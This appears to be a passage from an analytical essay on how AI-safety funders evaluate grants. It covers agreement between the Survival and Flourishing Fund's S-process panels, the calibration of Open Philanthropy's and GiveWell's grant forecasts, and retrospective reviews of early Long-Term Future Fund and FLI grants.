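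The bar may soon move again. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund expect donations to grow faster than the number of organisations able to use them, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. They cite Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending across all causes. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the departing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose a way to spend their remaining money that would not require lowering their bar significantly. The two funds could therefore apply quite different standards to the same proposal in the same year.

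During the argument over the video game, a fund manager wondered whether the public grants database should mark the grants made when the bar was lower. That would be an easy improvement. If each entry also gave the threshold in force and the application's average score, readers could at least tell the grants that managers loved from those that passed because there was money left.

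## Do evaluators who see the same applications agree?

A Long-Term Future Fund write-up usually comes from one manager, so readers seldom learn what colleagues thought of the same application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no reasons for its grants, but its 2025 table lists how much each of three panels gave to every successful applicant. Those sums come from the S-process, and readers who don't know how it works can easily misread them.

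### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The "S" stands for simulation. Recommenders read the applications and draw a curve for each one, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Most curves slope downwards, because the first $100,000 may pay for an essential salary and the fifth $100,000 for something the applicant could do without.

Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) why the shape of the funding curve matters. In 2021 recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the size of the largest useful grant, and how sharply the curve bent in between. This made it easier for an applicant who asked for $500,000 to get the first $100,000. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve from straight segments, so they could give the first $100,000 a very high priority and put little or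 no value on anything above it.

Recommenders work in panels. In 2024 each panel met three or four times for three hours each, and its members revised their curves as they investigated applicants and discussed their findings. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each of them, and these determine how much money each one directs. Nobody knows the recommenders' budgets until the end of the round, so recommenders also compete to persuade him.

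Software then distributes the money in turns. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, given what everybody has allocated so far. This continues until all the recommenders have spent their budgets, after which Tallinn can make some final adjustments. In 2025 the software also gave money on behalf of a "synthetic mean recommender", an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of the real ones' curves.

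Taking turns protects minority opinions. Suppose recommenders A, B and C have $20,000 each, and projects P and Q could each use $60,000. A thinks a dollar for P is worth 10 units, while B and C think it is worth nothing. All three value a dollar for Q at 5 units. The average is 3.3 for P and 5 for Q, so a committee that allocated the pooled money by average value would give Q all $60,000. If the recommenders take turns instead, A gives $20,000 to P, and B and C give a combined $40,000 to Q.

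The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody likes. Mowshowitz tells applicants that success depends mostly on finding a champion.

### What three panels did with 88 applications

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six sat on the Main panel, three on a Freedom panel that pays more attention to liberty, and three on a Fairness panel concerned with who holds power over AI and who benefits from it. All the panels could fund the same applicants. The table covers the 88 applications in the published results.

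| Panel | Money directed | Applications funded | Applications given nothing | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $14.97M | 60 | 28 | AI Futures Project, $1.53M |
| Freedom | $13.99M | 71 | 17 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.56M |
| Fairness | $1.8M | 21 | 67 | Centre for the Governance of AI, $318,000 |
| Synthetic mean | $3.58M | 31 | 57 | FAR AI, $676,000 |

Only nine applications got money from all three real panels, and 33 got it from just one. The Main and Freedom panels are the fairest comparison because they had similar amounts to give. One funded 60 of the 88 applications and the other funded 71, and 46 applications got money from both. If the two panels had picked at random, the expected overlap would have been about 48.

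That comparison is too harsh, because the table leaves out every application that all the panels rejected, and each of those is a case of agreement. About 120 proposals reached the 2025 round, according to the organisers' reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by a recommender from the 2026 round. Random picks from 120 proposals would overlap on

60 × 71 / 120 ≈ 36.

The overlap of 46 is clearly higher than chance would produce, so the panels agreed somewhat about which applicants deserved any funding. The Main and Fairness panels overlapped on 12 applications, compared with about 10 or 11 expected by chance.

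The panels agreed much less about who should get the most money. Only two applicants, the AI Policy Institute and Palisade Research, were among the ten largest recipients of both the Main and Freedom panels. None of the Fairness panel's ten largest recipients was on either of the other lists. For the 46 applications that both the Main and Freedom panels funded, the rank correlation between the sums they gave is about −0.1, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. Knowing that one of these panels gave an applicant a lot of money would therefore not help predict whether the other did.

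| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
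| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

MIRI and FAR AI resemble projects P and Q. One panel funded nearly all of MIRI's grant, while the synthetic average recommender allocated it nothing. FAR AI received fairly modest sums from the real panels but more than any other organization from the synthetic average recommender. The resemblance is imperfect because FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI had both accepted matching pledges on terms that raised their scores.

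Recommenders can also publicly distance themselves from a grant, as at least two did for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that still received $667,000. In seven cases, the Speculators, who make grants before the panels meet, paid an applicant more than the panels later recommended, by about $590,000 in total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000 from Speculators, but the panels recommended $85,000.

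### Why the sums exaggerate disagreement

Recommenders with almost the same opinions can fund completely different applicants. Suppose two recommenders have $50,000 each, and projects R and S can each use $50,000. The first values R at 10 and S at 9, and the second values R at 9 and S at 10. When they take turns, the first gives everything to R and the second gives everything to S. Someone who saw only their grants would think each considered the other's favourite worthless, although both thought the two projects excellent and nearly equal.

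A low sum can mean that someone else had already met the need. The Main panel's $46,000 for MIRI is hard to interpret because the Freedom panel was giving MIRI more than $1.5 million. Conflicts of interest may also explain the low sum. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, were two of the Main panel's six members. If they stepped aside, only four members could have supported MIRI.

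Recommenders also differ on purpose. In 2024 Mowshowitz gave less weight to programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He put more money into organisations whose value was hard to explain to other donors. He admired METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, and was confident that MIRI's staff deserved support. But both needed more money than he could provide, and other funders could easily see the value of their work, so he preferred to save most of his budget for applicants with fewer alternatives. He still saw value in giving organisations like these two a small grant as an endorsement.

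MIRI received $54,000 in that round, all from the Freedom panel on which Mowshowitz served. He was on the same panel a year later, when it gave MIRI 29 times as much. The increase may not mean that anyone thought better of MIRI's work, because the panel had far more money in 2025, and its other members or MIRI's needs may have changed.

Budgets explain much of the Fairness panel's record. Before the 2025 round, the fund expected the Freedom and Fairness panels to direct $2–4 million each. The Freedom panel ended up with $13.99 million and the Fairness panel with $1.8 million, or about $4.7 million and $600,000 per recommender. A recommender with $600,000 can't support 60 organisations at a useful scale, even if they like all of them. The difference in budgets also reflects the judgement of Tallinn, who could see all the panels' choices before deciding how far to follow them.

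The panels' different aims probably mattered less than their names suggest. In 2024, Mowshowitz asked how much weight the Freedom panel should give to freedom and was told to give it some, but not to exclude everything else. Few applications had a strong case based on freedom, so he mostly funded what seemed best to him and moved the freedom-related ones up his list. In 2025, the applications that applicants flagged for the Freedom panel received $11.82 million from all sources, less than that panel gave away. At least $2.2 million of its money must therefore have gone to other applications.

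A zero may also mean that nobody on the panel looked closely. In their reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the organisers explain that recommenders in 2026 had to skim all 200 or so proposals but form an opinion on only 50, and that the required workload was otherwise the same as the year before. They let recommenders claim proposals for deeper investigation, which is a sensible way to save time, but a recommender who leaves a proposal to a colleague hasn't rejected it.

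An application can also go unfunded because the money runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more grants for other donors to consider, beyond those Tallinn funded. The published grants don't distinguish an application that narrowly missed a panel's budget from one the panel considered useless.

Some curves don't reflect their author's views. The critical post describes an experienced recommender whose 2026 curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the post's author questioned this, the recommender changed the curves for some applicants. A recommender from that round replied that he might be the person described and that his original numbers made more sense in context, but he endorsed the rest of the criticism. The post's author also suspected that several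 colleagues had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values. Such mistakes can make people who agree appear to disagree, or hide real disagreement.

In an earlier round, in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its process at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that also used the S-process. According to the fund, the two had different recommenders but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The final sums are not independent evidence of whether the recommenders agreed, because where the awards overlapped, the fund treated one as part of the other and credited the shared money to Lightspeed Grants.

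In the 2026 results, some grants have a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 from Moskovitz for technical research by the Agent Foundations Field Network, which had received $165,000 in 2025. The AI & Democracy Foundation, whose entire $195,000 in 2025 had come from the Fairness panel, got at least $338,000 from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz. Both applicants received more than in 2025, so at least their appeal did not depend on one year's panels. The fund's combined list of grants shows how much each funder gave but doesn't divide the amounts among the panels, so it can't be used to compare panels as the 2025 table can.

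### What happened when scientists scored the same applications

Researchers who study science funding can remove many of these complications by giving reviewers the same applications and instructions, and no money to divide. Pier and colleagues did this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They reproduced the review procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, and examined how 43 reviewers scored and criticised 25 real applications.

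On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. Their written comments didn't agree either. Reviewers also differed in how they converted comments into scores, so one might list three weaknesses and give a good score, while another might list three and give a bad one. S-process recommenders face the same difficulty when they turn an opinion into a curve, which is harder to get right than a single score.

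*'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), an earlier paper by Pier and colleagues from the same project, compared four panels that had discussed the same pool of applications. After discussion, agreement increased within each panel but decreased between panels. Each panel seems to have settled on its own standard, so one panel's consensus is weak evidence that another would reach the same conclusion.

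Mowshowitz complained that in the 2024 S-process, the Freedom panel's three members could compare notes only with each other. If separate discussion affects recommenders as it does medical researchers, the three panels' judgments would have diverged even with identical aims and budgets. Recommenders interacted across panels much more in 2025, which should have reduced this effect.

In *When zero may not be zero* (2021), Erosheva, Martinková and Lee offered a less alarming interpretation of the zero agreement. The 2018 experiment used only high-quality applications, and reviewers will disagree more about which of several good applications is best than about whether a good one beats a bad one. Across the full range of submissions to the NIH and to another American review body, Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they looked only at the best applications,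 estimates of zero became likely.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose applications' true quality follows a bell curve, and a reviewer's error varies exactly as much as quality does. Real differences then account for half of the variation in scores. Now keep only the best 10% of applications. Their quality varies much less, with about 17% of the original variance, while the reviewers make the same errors as before. The share of the variation that reflects real differences falls to

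0.17 / (0.17 + 1) ≈ 15%.

The reviewers have become no less competent, but they now look almost random.

Alignment funders often work in this narrow range. Speculators remove weak applications before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders see them, and Mowshowitz found them a strong filter for quality. Evaluators could therefore often disagree about the remaining applications and still judge the whole pool well. But for an applicant near the funding bar, the result may depend mostly on who reads the application.

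### When is disagreement worth having?

Disagreement between evaluators is a problem when it comes from haste or confusion. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once and looked at a few of the linked documents. He compared the work to blitz chess. He was most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as an impressive result he could check or a recommendation from someone he trusted. Two evaluators who rely on such signals but know different people could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant, without either having found anything wrong with the project.

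*SFF is very suboptimal* says that its author thinks he read no application in full during the 2026 round, because they were so long. Recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries instead. Shared summaries could make recommenders agree more, but some of that agreement would only reflect errors in the summaries. Most recommenders were also new to the job and had little training. Even so, the author guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

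If disagreement is mostly error, relying on champions is a bad idea. Suppose six recommenders estimate a project's value and their estimates differ only by random error. On average, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.3 times the typical error. The project's champion is then the person who made the largest mistake in its favour, which is the same problem as the unilateralist's curse. Averaging the six estimates would cancel much of the error.

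The answer changes if the champion knows something that the others don't. In the example of P and Q, turn-taking moves $20,000 from Q to P. Each of those dollars would have been worth 5 units at Q. At P, each is worth 10 if A is right and nothing if B and C are right, so turn-taking does better than choosing by the average only if A is right more than half the time. Now suppose there are twelve recommenders, who all value a dollar for Q at 5 units. A values a dollar for P at 50, and the other eleven think it is worth nothing. The average for P is about 4.2, so a committee would still choose Q, but turn-taking does better if A is right more than one time in ten. Champions are most useful for projects that could succeed enormously, provided that strongly enthusiastic recommenders identify such projects at least slightly better than chance.

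MIRI is a good candidate for this treatment. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained mostly sceptical about its research while one outside reviewer was very enthusiastic, and its possible benefits are large and hard to verify. Averaging many opinions would probably leave such an organisation with little money every year. A lone enthusiast with five unimpressed colleagues is more likely to be mistaken about a workshop or a training course, because its possible benefits are smaller and easier to foresee.

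Some disagreements are about values rather than evidence. A Fairness recommender who wants poorer countries to have more influence over AI and a Main recommender who cares most about preventing extinction may predict the same results from a grant but value them differently. More time or better forms would not resolve their disagreement, and averaging their curves would not make either prediction more accurate. Tallinn has to decide how much he cares about each aim, and he expresses that decision through the size of each panel's budget.

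On Lightcone Commons, Habryka's newer platform, funders make this choice more openly. They can read almost all the evaluations before committing any money, simulate the results of following particular evaluators, and consult records of the evaluators' arguments to learn whose advice is reliable. Two funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders let them allocate. This pays them for careful work but also rewards persuasiveness, and a funder who can't yet see how earlier grants turned out may find it hard to tell a persuasive evaluator from an accurate one.

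## How accurate are funders' own forecasts about their grants?

Evaluators who write down predictions and check them later can learn whether their confidence is justified, even if nobody can yet tell what the research is worth. Open Philanthropy's staff have done this since early 2016, at first as an experiment, according to the funder's *Internal Forecasts* page. Javier Prieto, who later joined its forecasting team, reviewed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022).

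The staff member who investigates a grant writes an internal recommendation, which has an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has a probability, an outcome and a date, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. If the funder approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator usually marks them true or false when the grant comes up for renewal, or after the date has passed if the grant doesn't come up for renewal. Write-ups contained three to eight predictions each, with about one prediction for every $1 million granted.

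Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance team, listed several reasons for writing down numerical forecasts in an internal document. If an investigator writes only that success "seems likely", a colleague can't tell whether that means 55% or 90%. People also forget what they expected of a grantee unless they write it down.

### Scoring a 70% forecast

Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For *n* forecasts it is

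BS = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose an investigator gives a 70% chance that a grantee will hire two researchers within a year. If the grantee does, the forecast scores

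(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09,

and if not, it scores

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

If events of this kind really do happen 70% of the time, the investigator's average will be

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Now suppose the investigator believes 70% but writes 90% to make the grant sound more promising. The average becomes

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25,

which is no better than always saying 50%. Forecasters therefore get the best average by writing down what they actually believe.

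By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than 0.250 but slightly worse than the honest investigator's 0.21. Prieto compared it with the scores of two outside groups. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and users of the forecasting website Metaculus scored 0.150 as a group. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators, and could revise their forecasts as news came in, while the investigators made each forecast once and did not update it.

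### Why calibration was better than resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Prieto published the results for each range of probabilities and counted forecasts on the boundary between two ranges in the lower one.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
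| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Most rows are close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would achieve. The clear exception is the last row, where staff were nearly certain but three of the eight events did not happen. If each event had independently had a 95% chance, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence despite the small sample, unless the three failures came from the same troubled grant. Prieto advised the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy to lower predictions that feel almost certain.

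Good calibration doesn't require knowing much about particular grants. If half of all grantees reach their first milestone, an investigator who says 50% every time will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone choose between two applicants. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score combines the two qualities with the inherent uncertainty of the events, and Prieto's slides for a June 2022 workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), give the sum:

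miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

The miscalibration is tiny. The forecasts also help distinguish events that happen from those that don't, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. When half of all the events happen, resolution can range from 0 to 0.250, so 0.037 is about 15% of the maximum. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69% of events happening in one and 31% in the other.

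Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated mainly through training and by reflecting on how little they know. To improve resolution, they have to gather information about the particular grantee and use it carefully, but investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth spending more time on each forecast.

The choice of questions may matter too. An investigator who predicts whatever seems most uncertain will give many probabilities near 50% and have lower resolution than a colleague who predicts whether an established university will still exist next year. Prieto found no sign that the staff's forecasts became more accurate over time, but a gradual move towards harder questions could have hidden an improvement.

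Question choice could also explain why forecasts about distant events were about as accurate as forecasts about near ones. Nearly half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto thought investigators might avoid long-range questions that seem hopeless to forecast. Scores tend to improve with longer horizons on PredictionBook, a website where users pick their own questions, but accuracy fell with longer horizons in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions. Open Philanthropy's result is therefore poor evidence that its staff can predict where a research programme will stand in four years.

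### What the 743 forecasts can't show

Staff had scored only some of the predictions that were due. Of 1,345, they had marked 743 true or false and set aside another 115, for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The remaining 487 were overdue, many of them because they belonged to active grants that the funder might renew. If the overdue predictions turned out no better than chance, with an average score of 0.25, the combined average would be

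(743 × 0.217 + 487 × 0.25) / 1,230 ≈ 0.230.

The missing scores would have to average about 0.30 to make the combined score as bad as always saying 50%. That would take many confident mistakes, so including the missing scores probably wouldn't eliminate the forecasts' fairly small advantage over always saying 50%, but it could remove a large part of it.

Investigators also chose their own questions and usually scored the answers, because they were the ones who spoke to the grantee. They could have picked easy events or interpreted unclear results in their own favour without noticing. Outside scorers would reduce this bias, but Prieto worried about confidentiality and about strangers pestering grantees for details. Outsiders would also need long conversations with the investigator to understand many of the predictions.

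The predictions cover everything Open Philanthropy funded, from animal welfare to vaccines. Prieto didn't count them by type, but most of his examples concern milestones, such as hiring analysts within three months or finding about 100 advocates for further grants. Two come closer to measuring the value of the work: an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work is "very good" after two years. Both depend on the opinions of the funder or people it trusts, so they can come true even if the research achieves nothing.

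The Brier score is also a poor test of the guesses that matter most in hits-based giving. In the invented fund described earlier, grants were worth making at a 1 in 100 chance of success but not at 1 in 500. On average, a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.2% adds only

(0.01 − 0.002)² = 0.000064

to the score. Saying 60% about a hiring plan that really has a 50% chance adds 0.01, more than 150 times as much. A funder could therefore have an excellent Brier score while being five times too optimistic about its chances of a great success.

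Some Open Philanthropy staff doubted that writing predictions was valuable, partly because the predictions had little connection to decisions. Prieto pointed out that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance, so good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions. He was also "very scared" of Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. For example, investigators could improve their scores by predicting easier things. He wondered whether they should make fewer predictions about individual grants and more about broad strategic questions.

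### GiveWell's forecasts

*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than they expected, and events they considered likely happened somewhat less often. For instance, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. Open Philanthropy's lowest and highest forecasts missed in the same directions, although most of its gaps are small enough to be chance. GiveWell called its overall score reasonable but didn't publish a Brier score, so readers can't compare the two funders' resolution.

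GiveWell and its grantees were also often too optimistic about timing. In January 2022, GiveWell funded a programme that installs chlorine dispensers at water sources. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. By then, although the programme's outcomes were measurable, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. The forecast was still worth making because it concerned the grant's value, which alignment funders can rarely estimate in comparable units.

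Outsiders can check GiveWell's forecasts more easily because it publishes them on its grant pages. It has also put some of them on Metaculus, where the public could make predictions and competitors shared $2,250 in prizes for useful comments. Three GiveWell researchers judged each comment without knowing who wrote it, according to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell series*. Inviting public predictions is a cheap way to find out whether a forecast looks reasonable to someone who had no part in the grant, though it works best when the reasoning is already public. GiveWell planned to review all its forecasts every year and to train its researchers in forecasting.

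### How accurate are the forecasts about AI grants?

Open Philanthropy hasn't published an accuracy score for its AI grants. Prieto reported that three quarters of the focus areas he analysed had Brier scores below 0.25, so about a quarter did no better than someone who always says 50%. He didn't name the areas in either group.

A few grant pages show what the AI team's forecasts looked like. In 2016 the funder recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. The page records no outcome, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it comes true. If the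 forecast failed, the score also wouldn't show which condition the centre had missed. The funder partly controlled whether the centre met the spending condition, since its grant supplied about $1.1 million a year.

Other grant pages make predictions without probabilities, so nobody can score them. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it wrote that there was a "strong chance" it would renew the grant the following year, and it did. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 if "strong" meant 60% and 0.01 if it meant 90%. For its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) published questions to revisit later, including whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups. It gave no probabilities, though this question would have been fairly easy to forecast and score. The investigators may have recorded probabilities privately.

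The funder doesn't seem to have published new accuracy figures since 2022. In February 2024, *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced a forecasting team that would manage the internal predictions and occasionally publish what it learned. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grants. If write-ups still contain three to eight predictions each, the 226 AI grants it made in 2025 would add about 700 to 1,800 forecasts, enough for a separate calibration table once they come due.

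FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with AI, has tried to predict something closer to the usefulness of safety work. In mid-2026, its *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimated the chances that outside institutions would adopt or cite the work of organisations seeking funding. For Palisade Research, that outcome requires two documents from Congress or government agencies to explicitly refer to findings it publishes after August 2026. For AI Safety Camp, it requires recognised outsiders to build on or fund its projects in two separate cases, and hiring a participant or citing a project in passing doesn't count.

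FutureSearch makes separate forecasts for different donation sizes, including no donation. The difference between two of these forecasts is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual impact. Open Philanthropy's published examples don't include such an estimate. But the difference can be small. If a donation raises the chance of adoption from 12% to 15%, a forecaster has to be accurate to within a few percentage points for the comparison to be useful, unless the errors in the two forecasts largely cancel.

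Strict definitions make forecasts about grants easier to score but can miss real influence. Transluce makes tools for analysing the behaviour of AI systems, and FutureSearch believes many AI companies and government institutes already use them privately. But the predicted outcome will count only if two organisations name the tools in official evaluations, which institutions seldom do. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, FutureSearch warns donors that it predicts one outcome per proposal and gives less attention to red flags that barely affect it. Several of the forecasts run to the end of 2028, so donors who use them now do so before anyone can check how accurate the method is on these questions.

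## Do these criteria predict which research proves valuable?

A funder can forecast a grantee's next hire fairly well without knowing whether the grantee's research will matter. Someone has to go back years later and check what the grants produced to learn whether a strong track record, a clear path to impact or an endorsement predicts valuable work. Few people have done this for alignment grants. In 2019 Habryka wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers didn't have enough time for proper follow-ups, and that he expected to check results when grantees applied again. A fund that relies on repeat applications learns little about grantees who left the field.

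### What became of 23 early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published by the researcher Nuño Sempere in June 2021, reviews the grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had recently helped evaluate applications for the fund, suggested the project. Sempere searched Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where a lot of alignment research first appears, and consulted few other people. He aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

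He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. For each of the other 23, he asked whether the grantee had achieved the purpose stated in the published rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
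| Fell somewhat short | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little found to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and there was very little information about another six. The success rate is 48% if those last six all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, but didn't explain where the figure came from. He may have counted every grant without a known success as a failure, including the five he left out. The eleven known successes are 39% of the resulting 28 grants and 33% of their $998,650 total.

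That would be too pessimistic. When he followed up on some of the grants with little information online, some of the grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants with little information were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest, so little is known about what more than a third of the money produced.

Among the 17 grants in the table with a known outcome, six did better than expected, five about as well and six worse. A reader suggested that this is roughly what one would see if the evaluators' expectations were accurate, whether high or low. A fund that expected almost nothing from its grantees could see far more of them exceed expectations without funding any better research.

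The table also has no row for enormous successes, which hits-based giving depends on. One of the six grants in the top row could have been worth more than all the others together, or there may have been no such grant among the 23. If each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of enormous success, the chance that all 23 fall short of it is 0.99²³, or about 79%.

Sempere showed the full review to some of the fund's managers but published only two of his assessments, because a negative public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. One of the two covers Kocherga, the meeting place in Moscow. Its founder, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told him that the $50,000 grant had kept it running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere couldn't easily check this because the website is in Russian. He judged that the grant had been as successful as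 expected, although the case for Kocherga's impact looked much the same to him as it had three years earlier.

The other assessment covers Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. They averaged about 20,000 views when he got his $39,000 grant in 2019, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the result better than expected. He added that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which he couldn't measure.

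### Did experienced applicants do better?

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have "done significantly better". Gooen read the full review and got a similar impression, though he distinguished people who had already produced something useful from people who merely seemed prestigious. This is the most direct evidence that any of the evaluators' usual reasons predicts results. It supports track record, the reason they use most often, which 22 of the 23 write-ups in the earlier tally mention.

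It is still weak evidence. Sempere didn't publish how many experienced and inexperienced grantees fell into each row. Suppose nine of the 17 grantees with known outcomes were experienced, and seven of them did well, compared with four of the eight newcomers. The success rates would be 78% and 50%, but even if experience made no difference, the experienced group would get seven or more of the eleven successes by chance about a quarter of the time.

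The method may also favour experienced people. Someone who has published for years has a website, an audience and colleagues who link to their work, so a quick search is more likely to find what they did with a grant. A newcomer may have done equally good work that few people have seen. Sempere also knew each grantee's background when he rated the results. He acknowledged a similar problem with his finding that grantees with well-defined research plans tended to do better, since he might have been calling a plan vague after seeing it fail. A second reviewer who saw only the finished work, without names, would be a useful check on both findings.

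Sempere thought relying on this finding would have a drawback even if it is right. Funders would in effect ask people to work for free until they had proved themselves, which favours those who can afford to.

### When funders check their own grants

Open Philanthropy published an earlier review of a larger group of projects, which came from the first formal competition for AI safety research grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the competition in 2015. Nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and the institute supported 37 projects in all.

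About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though it was "not completely confident" which projects its money had made possible. A year and a half into the projects, its staff read the first-year reports of these eight and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Six of the eight marginal projects went fairly well, which is a good result for marginal projects, but with so few of them, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The staff also published no comparable count for the 29 projects above the bar. If 22 of those also went fairly well, the success rates above and below the bar would be almost the same, which would suggest that the panel's ranking near the bar predicted very little. The ranking would look much more predictive if 28 had gone fairly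 well.

The page does sort many of the projects by Daniel Dewey's judgements of them. Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He thought it probably wouldn't have funded the six policy and strategy projects, and that eight projects by people within effective altruism would quite likely have gone ahead in some form anyway. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

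Open Philanthropy's staff also became more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as relevant to AI safety, win the grant and then carry on as before. These applicants have good records and their proposals have a plausible path to impact, so the two most common reasons for making a grant both wrongly favor funding them.

In its original rationale, Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the competition's winners. That gap looks more important now that deep learning is the basis of almost all advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought one cause might be that strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the application was long and the grants were small. It also wrote at the time that it wanted to fund a broad range of research directions because nobody could be confident which would turn out to matter, but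 the range a competition funds depends on who is willing to apply.
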